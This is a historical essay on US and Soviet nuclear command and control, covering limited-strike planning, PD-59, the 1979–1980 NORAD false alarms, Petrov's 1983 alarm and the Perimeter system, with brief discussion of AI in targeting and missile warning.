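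If no suitable plan existed, the staff would have to make one. The reviewers in 1969 found this easiest when a strike was small and no missile needed a new target. The Air Force later installed equipment that let Minuteman III crews change targets from the control centre in well under an hour, which removed one delay. The staff would still have to estimate the fallout and civilian deaths, keep other forces out of the way and present the result to the President. Brown wrote that nobody had yet found an acceptable way for the President and the military organisations to work together while events moved quickly.

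The planners also have to decide how many warheads to send. If each has an 80 per cent chance of working (an invented figure), sending one to each of the four airfields gives a 41 per cent chance of destroying them all. Sending two to each raises the chance to 85 per cent, but then the Soviet Union sees eight warheads coming instead of four.

Soviet officers would have to recognise a limited strike as limited while it was still in the air. The shortest route from the Minuteman silos in Montana to the Caucasus passes close to Moscow, so until the last few minutes Soviet radars might show eight warheads heading for the capital. The small number would reassure officers who trusted their equipment to count everything, but alarm those who suspected an attempt to kill the leadership before a larger attack. A submarine in the Mediterranean could use a different route, but firing might reveal its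 position. Planners had evidently considered such problems, because the 1974 guidance let a President rule out flights over the Soviet Union during an attack on China.

The President could explain the strike over the direct communications link with Moscow. But Soviet leaders would have about half an hour to receive the message, decide whether to believe it and restrain their own forces.

Soviet leaders would also need working sensors to see that an attack was small. The guidance from the Office of the Secretary of Defense called for options that spared these sensors and the communications that carried their data. Yet the selected attack on Soviet nuclear forces included the same sensors among its targets, because they could help Soviet leaders launch their missiles before American warheads arrived. The guidance left the choice to the President, and the planners also listed the sensors among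 the things he could spare.

### The 24-hour pause

Once the warheads have landed, the President needs to know what they hit. In 1969, finding out would have taken more than a week, far longer than the pause. By 1977, according to the report that Brzezinski forwarded, the Pentagon expected its command centre to keep receiving strike reports, news of nuclear explosions and reconnaissance during a limited war. If that information did not arrive and aircraft kept flying from one of the airfields, the President could not tell whether the Soviet Union was defying the threat or two warheads had failed.

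Meanwhile the threat of a larger attack has to remain credible. NSDM-242 provided for a strategic reserve force for the first time. Submarines were the best place for one because the Soviet Union could not easily find them, but they were among the hardest forces to command because communications with them while submerged were slow and easily disrupted. The flying command posts were vulnerable too. Wainstein and colleagues cite a 1972 study which found that the aircraft stood on 15-minute alert at bases that a submarine's missiles might reach in 13.8 minutes. The President's advisers would know that a longer pause gave the Soviet Union more time to cut the President off from the reserve.

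The President also needs someone to negotiate with. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that the SIOP of Nixon's time already allowed a President to spare the main command installations in Moscow and Beijing to keep lines of communication open. But the largest attacks also targeted the national leadership. Soviet leaders who had survived the airfield strike would know that the next one might target them, which could lead them either to settle or to fire first.

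The exchange can stop only if both sides accept the same stopping point. Suppose the Soviet Union answers by destroying four NATO airfields in Turkey and then proposes a ceasefire. The President must either accept it with Soviet divisions still in Iran or end the pause by striking again. Brown recognised in his report that neither side might achieve all its aims in a settlement. A ceasefire would also have to reach every commander on both sides who already had permission to use nuclear weapons. The President could have cancelled the original strike at any time before launch and can still refuse to order a second, but could not recall the eight warheads once they were launched.

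### Carter and PD-59

Carter asked in 1977 how the United States would conduct a nuclear war. Brzezinski told him that the procedure for a limited nuclear war was "not very realistic", because the Soviet Union preferred to attack command and control at the start of a conflict. Carter wrote "certain target" in the margin where Brown's staff described the damage from an attack on command and control. Brzezinski summarised that the United States had a doctrine and targeting for limited nuclear war but lacked some of the defences that would make it practical.

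Brown recommended keeping NSDM-242 for the time being, partly because a complete replacement would take at least two years to turn into a new SIOP. In January 1979 he announced a revised approach called the "countervailing strategy". A White House memorandum held by the National Security Archive then proposed a directive to replace NSDM-242. Carter signed the directive as Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980.

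The now-declassified PD-59 kept the prepared options but also called for staffs that could design new ones at short notice during a war. Command, communications and intelligence would have to last through a long exchange, so that commanders could find a target, strike it and look again before choosing the next. The directive also gave more attention to Soviet military forces and command centres as targets.

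This approach relied more heavily on the parts of the system that the earlier reviews had found weakest, because designing a new strike on the third day of a war is much harder than ordering a prepared one. Ronald Reagan's administration nevertheless extended the policy in its own directive, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that the 1974 framework has endured.

### The dispute over control

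Four civilian analysts published detailed criticisms of the idea that a nuclear war could be kept limited in the early 1980s. Desmond Ball, in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), examined the command posts, satellites and radio links one by one and concluded that control would become very hard to maintain after some tens of strategic warheads had exploded. John Steinbruner, in *Nuclear Decapitation* (1981), thought that about 50 weapons would probably be enough to prevent any coherent direction of American forces. He worried most about the incentive this vulnerability created. If war seemed unavoidable, each side would gain most by attacking the other's command system first, but a limited war required leaving that system intact.

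Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that alerts could be dangerous before any weapon exploded. Each side's sensors monitored the other's forces so closely that an alert on one side could cause an alert on the other, and alerts also relaxed peacetime safeguards. He compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, complained in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that analysts counted the missiles that would survive an attack but neglected whether anyone could order their use. A command system that could not endure would push leaders towards a quick, large response, whatever their directives called for.

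Officials had reached similar conclusions in secret, which lends weight to these outsiders' arguments. The estimate of February 1972 was at least as pessimistic as Steinbruner's. The Fletcher Committee had doubted as early as 1961 that leaders could make good use of so many choices.

Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official who had worked on PD-59, replied in *The Countervailing Strategy* (1981) that the policy did not assume a nuclear war could be won or kept limited. It was meant to persuade Soviet leaders that they could not win at any level of fighting, including one at which an all-out American response would not be credible. Brown had conceded in 1977 that key questions about controlling escalation might be unanswerable, but he thought some effort was worthwhile even with a low chance of success, because so much was at stake and no other approach was clearly better.

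The two sides were partly answering different questions. Ball and Steinbruner showed that control would probably collapse once warheads started to fall on command centres. Eight warheads on four airfields would leave both command systems almost intact, so their evidence applies less to the first strike than to the third or fourth. The enemy would choose what happened in between, and the American government had admitted in its own reviews that it could not predict that choice. Slocombe and Brown had a strong case for giving a President some alternative to launching thousands of warheads, but a much weaker case for expecting it to work.

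Critics also charged that small options made nuclear war thinkable. Whether this is right depends on which side uses nuclear weapons first. If the Soviet Union had already made a limited nuclear attack, it would have shown that it understood limits of some kind, and a small reply would risk less than a large one. If the United States made a limited strike in answer to a conventional invasion, as in the example above, it would have no such evidence. The strike would be the first nuclear explosion of the war, and Soviet leaders would have to work out its limits for themselves.

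### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a large war game called Proud Prophet at the National Defense University in Washington. The best-known account is in Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). He writes that the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, took part in secret, and that the game drew on real war plans. The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, among other strategies. The Soviet side answered them with a much larger attack rather than treating them as an invitation to bargain. The game ended in a general nuclear war that killed about half a billion people in the first exchanges.

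The government has released an after-action report with heavy deletions, so outsiders cannot check how each move led to the next. Americans played the Soviet leaders, and a single game cannot establish how likely its outcome would be in a real crisis. The game does show that experienced officials could order strikes they regarded as limited and fail to convey that intent to other Americans, who shared their language and training. Bracken believes the result led the Reagan administration to abandon limited nuclear strategies. The game may have changed how senior officials talked, but limited options remained part of American planning.

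### Adaptive planning in the 2020s

Planners now use the term "adaptive planning" for preparing or changing strikes as events unfold, which is much of what Packard wanted in 1969. Saltini and colleagues describe how it might work with artificial intelligence. They inferred much of their account from public documents because the details are secret.

Satellites, drones and other sensors keep a database of possible targets up to date. Software compares new information with the commander's objectives and ranks the targets by threat, importance and current position. It may suggest which aircraft, submarine or missile should attack each target and prepare the technical details of the attack. Targeting officers, who can see the data behind a recommendation, approve, change or reject it. Secure networks then carry the decision to the forces. After a strike, sensors monitor for signs of a nuclear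 explosion, satellites photograph the damage, and analysts review the results before updating the target list.

In the Iranian example, this would help most with preparation and damage assessment. If the Soviet aircraft moved to a fifth airfield during the pause, the software could quickly find the aircraft and propose a new strike. But the ranking that Saltini and colleagues describe rests on military considerations, and Brown's planners never found a good measure of political effect that a programmer could add. If the fifth airfield is beside a city, the President may want to spare it even though it has become the most important target. Unless someone has entered that limit as a withhold, the software will rank the airfield first and an officer will have to notice the conflict. Better targeting software also would not help the enemy's radar operators understand what is flying towards them.

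### Presidents and their options

Demand for smaller nuclear options has come partly from Presidents' reactions to the large ones. *A Sobering Duty*, a 2025 study by Kos and Rebecca Davis Gibbons for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined each President's experience of nuclear command and found that most were horrified by the existing plans, especially those for total nuclear war. Many made nuclear threats, but they tried to avoid nuclear use, and they consulted advisers without always taking their advice. Kennedy's questions about SIOP-62 fit this pattern. A President who dislikes the large plan may still refuse the small one, so knowing that a limited option exists gives an enemy little idea whether anyone would order it.

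Presidents have also had little practice. Official notes that appear to date from August 1972 (Unredacted, 2015) record one participant's view that a President should spend about two days after the inauguration going through the options and their consequences, to understand them "in his bones". NSDM-242 called for exercises, but Brzezinski told Carter in 1977 that these had never taken place. He described Carter's own drills and trip on the airborne command post as "giant strides" by comparison.

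## False missile warnings, 1960 to 1983

Every nuclear option depends on someone telling the President that an attack is under way. From 1960 onwards, much of what that person knew came from radars, satellites and computers. These machines did not choose the response, but a report of 200 incoming missiles would greatly change the President's choices, and several times such reports were false.

### From sensor to President

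*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate inquiry, describes the American system. The satellites compared the heat they detected with recordings of earlier Soviet launches. NORAD's computers in Colorado analysed the satellite and radar data and sent the results to three other command posts: SAC's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws, the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check NORAD's analysis against the sensor data.

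If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the duty officers held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would add the President, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

The table combines the senators' account, warning times from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and a 1975 estimate of Minuteman's launch time from the Archive's collection on launch on warning (2019).

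| Stage | Land-based missile | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight | About 30 minutes | Perhaps 15 minutes, or much less |
| Satellite report | Soon after launch, 25 to 30 minutes before impact | Soon after launch |
| Radar report | About 15 minutes before impact | 3 to 7 minutes before impact, with 1960s radars |
| Minuteman launched and at high altitude | About 7 minutes after the President's decision | About 7 minutes after the President's decision |

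A President who waited for radar to confirm an attack by land-based missiles would have 15 minutes left before impact. Launching the Minuteman missiles would take seven of those minutes, leaving eight for the conferences, the telephone call and the decision. If the missile came from a submarine, there might be no time left. Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to threaten silos, but they could destroy bomber bases and command posts. SAC therefore sent its bomber crews to their aircraft before anyone knew whether a warning was true.

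Many natural events look like a missile launch to an infrared sensor, so a system set to detect every launch will also report some of these events. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine ones, about 12 a day, and 69 about possible threats. Over those 18 months four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. A falling rocket body caused one in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered it as a submarine-launched missile, and a Soviet training launch caused another in March 1980. Faults in NORAD's computers caused the other two. Nobody had counted the warnings caused by the equipment itself, but NORAD officials guessed there were two or three a year.

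### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

In October 1960 a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after its signals bounced off the moon. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and it may match the echo to the wrong one. If a radar sent a pulse every 40 milliseconds, for example, a moon echo that took 2,570 milliseconds would arrive 10 milliseconds after the latest pulse. A computer that matched the echo to that pulse would place the object 1,500 kilometres away instead of 385,000.

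*The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, a Gulf News list of famous alarms, says that the radar reported dozens of missiles and NORAD went to its maximum alert. The National Security Archive, which published extracts from the history by Wainstein and colleagues, mentions only a report of an attack that people quickly understood to be false. The maximum-alert claim therefore needs better evidence.

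The officers had no warning satellites to consult, because the first ones entered service about ten years later. In July 1960, the National Security Council's Planning Board had already doubted that the new radars could give reliable early warning. The board considered it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning, since nobody could recall them after launch.

### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

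On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack. Harold Brown wrote an explanation for Carter, which Odom (1979) sent to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

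Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed problems within a minute because they also had data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. According to Brown, officials concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, and nobody called the conference that would have included the President. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President aboard.

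NORAD's own view at the time is less clear. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. But documents the National Security Archive later published indicate that, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded an attack was under way. Brown and NORAD both had reason to present the episode as well handled.

The 1979 false alarm at NORAD occurred when test software passed into the live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. Popular accounts often mistakenly say that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

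Brown told Carter in a top-secret memorandum that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. However, Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes bomber crews going to their planes. These accounts may exaggerate the military reaction by combining separate events, since bomber crews did go to their planes during the alarms of June 1980.

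Sources also disagree about which alarm a well-known story about Brzezinski describes. As Robert Gates retold it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Burr, in 2001, also placed it in 1980 but attributed it to the exercise tape. The hour fits June better, but the story relies on memory and may combine two alarms.

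Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev's complaint had some merit. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

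### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's account to Carter, begins with 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June the display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because the duty officer's instructions required this on any indication of an attack. SAC telephoned NORAD, where the screens were clear. Several minutes later SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then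 showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference triggered its own routine procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real missile from the Soviet Union would have landed.

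Engineers tried to reproduce the fault by running the system in the same configuration, and the false missile warnings reappeared on 6 June. A program that NORAD had added to block them failed. SAC's crews started their engines again, but this time the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

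The fault had lasted partly because NORAD could not see the messages it was sending. Its own screen received data by a different route and stayed correct. NORAD added a display of those messages and stopped using the attack format to test the lines. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were more critical. Their 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, attributes the system's shortcomings to poor management and to unsuitable computers from the military's worldwide command programme, WWMCCS. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and put the cost of the repairs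 at more than $16 million. The two judgements are compatible, because nobody was preparing to fire a missile, but a faulty 46-cent part had led bomber crews to start their engines and a command aircraft to take off.

The senators also raised the less discussed problem of whether the officers, who had recognised bad data, could have recognised a real attack that began while they were still looking for a computer fault.

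### Petrov's satellite alarm, September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The study relies heavily on memoirs and interviews because few documents exist.

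The satellites had formally entered service only nine months earlier. A computer processed their signals and reported one launch, then several more a few minutes later, which triggered a "missile attack" warning. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators saw no missiles in the satellite's picture. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and that a real one would involve far more than five missiles, the number usually given for this warning. He also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

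bidt, a German research institute, says that under the regulations Petrov should have passed on the warning, and that his decision prevented a nuclear strike and counter-strike. However, Podvig thinks the computer had already sent the alarm all the way to the General Staff. What Petrov added was his assessment that it was false. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to treat the attack as real. The most serious step it could have started was a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to travel through the system but does not launch anything. Soviet procedure then called for waiting until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack.

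In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The computer sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, and officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

### Launch on warning

On 1 October 1979, the United States made warning more important to its war plan by adding an option to the SIOP called launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs defined in the same way as launch on warning. The radar in Oregon mistook the falling rocket for a missile two days after this change, and the exercise data appeared on NORAD's screens five weeks after it.

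Planners wanted the option of launching on warning because Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy Minuteman silos. If the Minutemen were launched first, the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. In 1968, SAC's planners had called "fire on warning" the best military answer to one form of this threat, though they thought it politically unacceptable. Harold Brown, then outside the government but advising on arms control, argued around 1970 that the mere possibility of a launch on warning would make a Soviet first strike unattractive. The option could then deter an attack even if no President ever used it. In 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning. In the mid-1970s, the Air Force planned to demonstrate the option by launching a test Minuteman from California on a satellite's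 warning, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense cancelled the launch.

The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's 2019 collection also contain many objections by government officials to launch on warning. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn of the National Security Council staff reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, questioned whether governments should fire missiles on a "possibly fallible reading of signals". Paul Nitze, known for his hard line on the Soviet Union, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a President could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The study added that if communications with the President failed, someone else, fully briefed, would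 have to take over at once.

Odom asked for the new option to be withdrawn from the SIOP. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. Many of the option's targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty, and the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a larger strike a few minutes later. His memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

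Launch on warning undermines a graded response because the President has no time to ask for anything new. One State Department analyst suggested in the early 1970s that a President might answer an attack with 200 to 300 Minutemen aimed at military targets away from cities. But planners would have to prepare that strike in advance, and the President would have to know within minutes what the Soviet missiles were aimed at. In practice, the President could only choose a prepared option or wait. The prepared option began as an attack by Minutemen alone, but SAC persuaded Brown that it needed bombers and submarines too, and in the 1980s it became one of the plan's major attacks.

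In June 1980 SAC's bomber crews started their engines on a false warning and then shut them down. Even bombers already in the air could have turned back, but a Minuteman missile launched on the same warning could not have been recalled. Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive allowed for this difference. It called for readiness to launch bombers on warning, but said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". The directive was still meant to keep Soviet planners unsure what an American President would do.

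The option might not have worked. A mid-1981 Pentagon report examined a hypothetical attack that began with submarine missiles and left 3.5 minutes before the command system came under attack. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

### How much credit people deserve

Officials drew a reassuring lesson from these alarms. Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" ruled out an irretrievable mistake. Writers on artificial intelligence often say much the same about Petrov. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that a "human margin" kept 1983 from being the last year of recorded history.

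People judged the warnings correctly, but in the American cases they could check them against other information. In 1979 the officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. In 1980 they could also telephone NORAD. If they had had only NORAD's processed report and a few minutes to act, they might have been much less sceptical. Petrov had the weakest check, since the picture he consulted came from the same satellites as the alarm. He relied more on his own sense of what a real attack would look like and, as Chatham House notes, on experience of an unreliable system.

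Independent sensors are a safeguard because they rarely give false alarms at the same time. Suppose a satellite gives one false alarm a year and a radar gives 50 (the radar figure is invented). If their errors are unrelated, both will falsely report an attack within 15 minutes of each other about once in 350 years. But a simulated attack can put satellite and radar reports on the same screen at once, as the exercise data did. In 1979, the protection came from separate communication lines as well as separate sensors. Strategic Command still uses two physically different kinds of sensor to judge a possible attack, according to the Nautilus Institute.

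The record of success is also short. If officers mishandled one serious alarm in ten, they would still handle four in a row correctly about two times in three. The sample is biased too, because if an alarm had started a nuclear war, historians would probably not have survived to study it. False alarms also cannot show how officers would respond to a real attack.

The United States was not in a direct confrontation with the Soviet Union during any of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have been more nervous in a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. People also contributed to the problem, as when someone decided to run test software on NORAD's live computer. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres a false order to go on alert. Staff at one centre put their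 unit on alert, while those at the others recognised the mistake.

### Artificial intelligence in warning

Some proposals would use artificial intelligence to improve the checking of missile warnings. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data. If it confirmed or dismissed an alarm sooner, leaders would have more time to decide and to calm a crisis. But it might also raise a false alarm. The use of artificial intelligence in warning is now part of the debate over replacing the American command system, which Hays (2026) examines in *On the Precipice* for the Federation of American Scientists.

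Better pattern recognition would have helped with some of these faults more than others. A model trained on enough radar data might have learned to recognise the moon, and one trained on satellite images might have correctly classified the light that triggered the Soviet false alarm in 1983. The exercise data would have been harder to identify as false because it simulated an attack. Better pattern recognition would not have prevented the false warning caused by the faulty chip, because the chip changed the message after the computers had finished their analysis.

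People could also trust a more accurate system too much. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 1 per cent. If engineers make false alarms 100 times rarer, that chance rises to about 50 per cent. Half of the alarms are still false, but false alarms come about 2,700 years apart, so an officer on duty will almost certainly never have seen one. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew how often it went wrong.

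The Irregular Warfare Center fears that new military systems give faster, higher-confidence results than Petrov's console, are harder to understand, and are designed to shorten the time between detection and decision. It says all nine nuclear-armed states have such systems, a claim that is hard to verify because much about their warning systems is secret. The concern about time applies however many states have them. If a model confirms an attack five minutes sooner, a President could use those minutes to think, but planners could also use them to make launch on warning practical where the 1981 report had found it impractical.

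## Soviet automated command and the Perimeter system

Soviet leaders had less time than American ones to judge a missile warning, because the Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States. Podvig thinks even the Soviet satellites could only confirm an attack, without giving the leadership more time to decide. Soviet planners therefore concentrated on how to deliver a retaliation order after American warheads had begun to land. From the late 1960s they automated the delivery of that order. In the 1980s they added Perimeter, a system for launching missiles if nobody in Moscow was left to give the order.

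### From sealed packets to Signal

In the 1950s the Soviet government controlled its nuclear weapons mainly by storing them away from the forces that would use them. Specialised crews had to assemble the earliest weapons from parts. The industry that made the weapons also stored and delivered them, until a new directorate of the Ministry of Defence, the 12th GUMO, took over in 1958. In the same year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the Soviet Union deployed its first unit of intercontinental missiles. These missiles stood on duty without warheads, which would have had to be brought from storage before a launch. This slow process gave leaders a long time to change their minds.

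Silo-based missiles ended this arrangement in the second half of the 1960s. The custodians now installed the warhead and handed the armed missile to the launch crew. From then on, political control depended on who could send a launch order and on what the crew needed to carry it out.

The General Staff, which directs the armed forces, sent the order over ordinary military communications. Crews compared its code with one they already held. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes crews opening sealed packets by hand to find their instructions, and says headquarters could not recall an order once it was sent. Much of his account comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on missile communications and later wrote his own book about them.

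Signal began to replace the packets in the late 1960s. It carried a small set of fixed commands from the missile forces' headquarters to their units. In the mid-1970s an improved version, Signal-M, extended the automatic link to the launch sites, and in the 1980s Signal-A was meant to let headquarters change a missile's target remotely. Lewis and Tertrais mention a separate network, KSBU, for aircraft and submarines. As with Minuteman, the coded messages were fast and hard to misread, but headquarters could use them only to order actions prepared in advance.

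The designers followed a strategy that a government commission had recommended after rival missile bureaus fought over it in a dispute known as the "small civil war". Officials considered launch on warning at the time but rejected it. They chose to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so the command network had to survive too. According to Podvig, the designers also required an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could show that a network was that safe, and the Fletcher Committee had already warned against trusting such small calculated probabilities.

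### Who had to agree

Kazbek, the network that connected Soviet leaders to this machinery, became fully operational in 1985. Its terminal, the Cheget, fitted in a briefcase. The General Secretary of the Communist Party and the defence minister each had one, and the chief of the General Staff probably did too. The Kavkaz communications system let them confer during a surprise attack.

An alarm from the warning system included a rough estimate of the attack's size, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Once the General Staff's command centre had validated the alarm, its duty officer would arrange a conference call. If the leaders agreed, they would use their Chegets to send the preliminary command. They could do this on uncertain evidence because the command only opened the network to a launch order. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and could still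 decide not to respond. Podvig writes that they might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident.

Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary, unlike an American President, could not order a launch alone. The details are less clear. Bruce Blair writes in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that the General Secretary and the defence minister sent separate codes, which the chief of the General Staff combined before adding his own. Yarynich writes only that the three prepared the authorisation together. According to Blair, the political leaders had the right to use nuclear weapons, but the chief of the General Staff and the service commanders had the ability to do so.

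The General Staff had a good deal of power. It held the codes that went to the missile units, and Lewis and Tertrais describe the Cheget as neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. But Podvig says that the preliminary command required the national leadership's authorisation. Both statements can be true if the leaders could give that authorisation without the Cheget, but they leave open whether the General Staff could have launched the missiles on its own.

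### Central locks and trusted officers

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who could authorise use | The President alone | Probably three officials together |
| What the leader's case was for | Choosing among strike options | Sending permission |
| Where the unlocking codes were | Strategic Command and the units | General Staff |
| Permission in advance | Senior commanders from 1957 to 1968; air defence until 1992 | None known outside Perimeter |

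The Soviet Union relied more than the United States on central technical barriers. In peacetime, its launch equipment physically could not carry out an order until the preliminary command arrived. The United States put more trust in procedures and in its officers, so it issued predelegation orders and deployed submarines without coded locks.

The contrast was weaker in the early 1960s, when Kennedy was putting coded locks on American weapons in Europe. Soviet weapons had no comparable devices at the time and depended on custody. The Soviet system also relied on trusted people, since two officers still had to act together to launch a missile.

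Central barriers also meant that if an American strike destroyed the leadership and the General Staff, loyal Soviet crews might be unable to launch working missiles. Perimeter was a narrower solution to this problem than predelegation, which would have meant trusting officers far from Moscow with a decision that the party had never shared with them.

### How Perimeter would work

In 1959, before Perimeter was built, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically". Perimeter was a troubled, "partially automatic" project when Yarynich was assigned to perfect it, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Engineers first tested it in 1984, and it went on duty the next year.

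The leadership had to act first. According to Podvig, the preliminary command opened the network to a launch order and gave conditional permission to at least one reserve command post. Lewis and Tertrais write that either the Kremlin or the General Staff could activate the system, which would give the military a larger role.

Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory then had to be confirmed, and the reserve post had to have lost contact with both the political leadership and the General Staff. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a Wired article that also describes a timer. If the line to the General Staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that officials who could order a response were still alive. If the line failed, launch authority passed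 to whoever was on duty in the reserve post, a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

The crew would launch command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these missiles stood in silos hardened against blast and electromagnetic pulse. In flight they would broadcast coded orders to the surviving missiles, bypassing every headquarters in between. The blog Russian Defense Policy reports that the Soviet Union also deployed a command missile called Gorn with its SS-20 medium-range missiles. The United States had similar rockets, the radio-equipped Minutemen, until 1991, but SAC's commander would have used them to pass on an order, whereas Perimeter's crew would give the order themselves.

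In a hypothetical example, the leaders send the preliminary command at 10.00, after a warning of a massive launch, and a missile from a submarine destroys central Moscow at 10.10. The bunker crew receive reports of explosions and try every line to the General Staff. If an alternate headquarters answers at 10.20, the crew have no authority to launch, but if nobody answers, they can launch the command missiles. If the leaders had died before sending the preliminary command, the crew could not have launched them, so Perimeter could not guarantee a response to an attack without warning.

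Russia appears to have kept the system. A post on Podvig's website, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, is titled "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists three missiles, deployed from 2022, that carry a "command and control module" called Sirena-M in place of warheads. These may be modern command missiles, but the Bulletin does not connect them to Perimeter.

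### Whether a person still decides

Some of the disagreement is about names. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, calls Perimeter the Dead Hand. Podvig, Lewis and Tertrais reserve that name for a fully automatic version that never became operational. RAND describes the Dead Hand as an existing automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". That description would fit Perimeter if "oversight" means supervision from Moscow, but not if it means any human decision.

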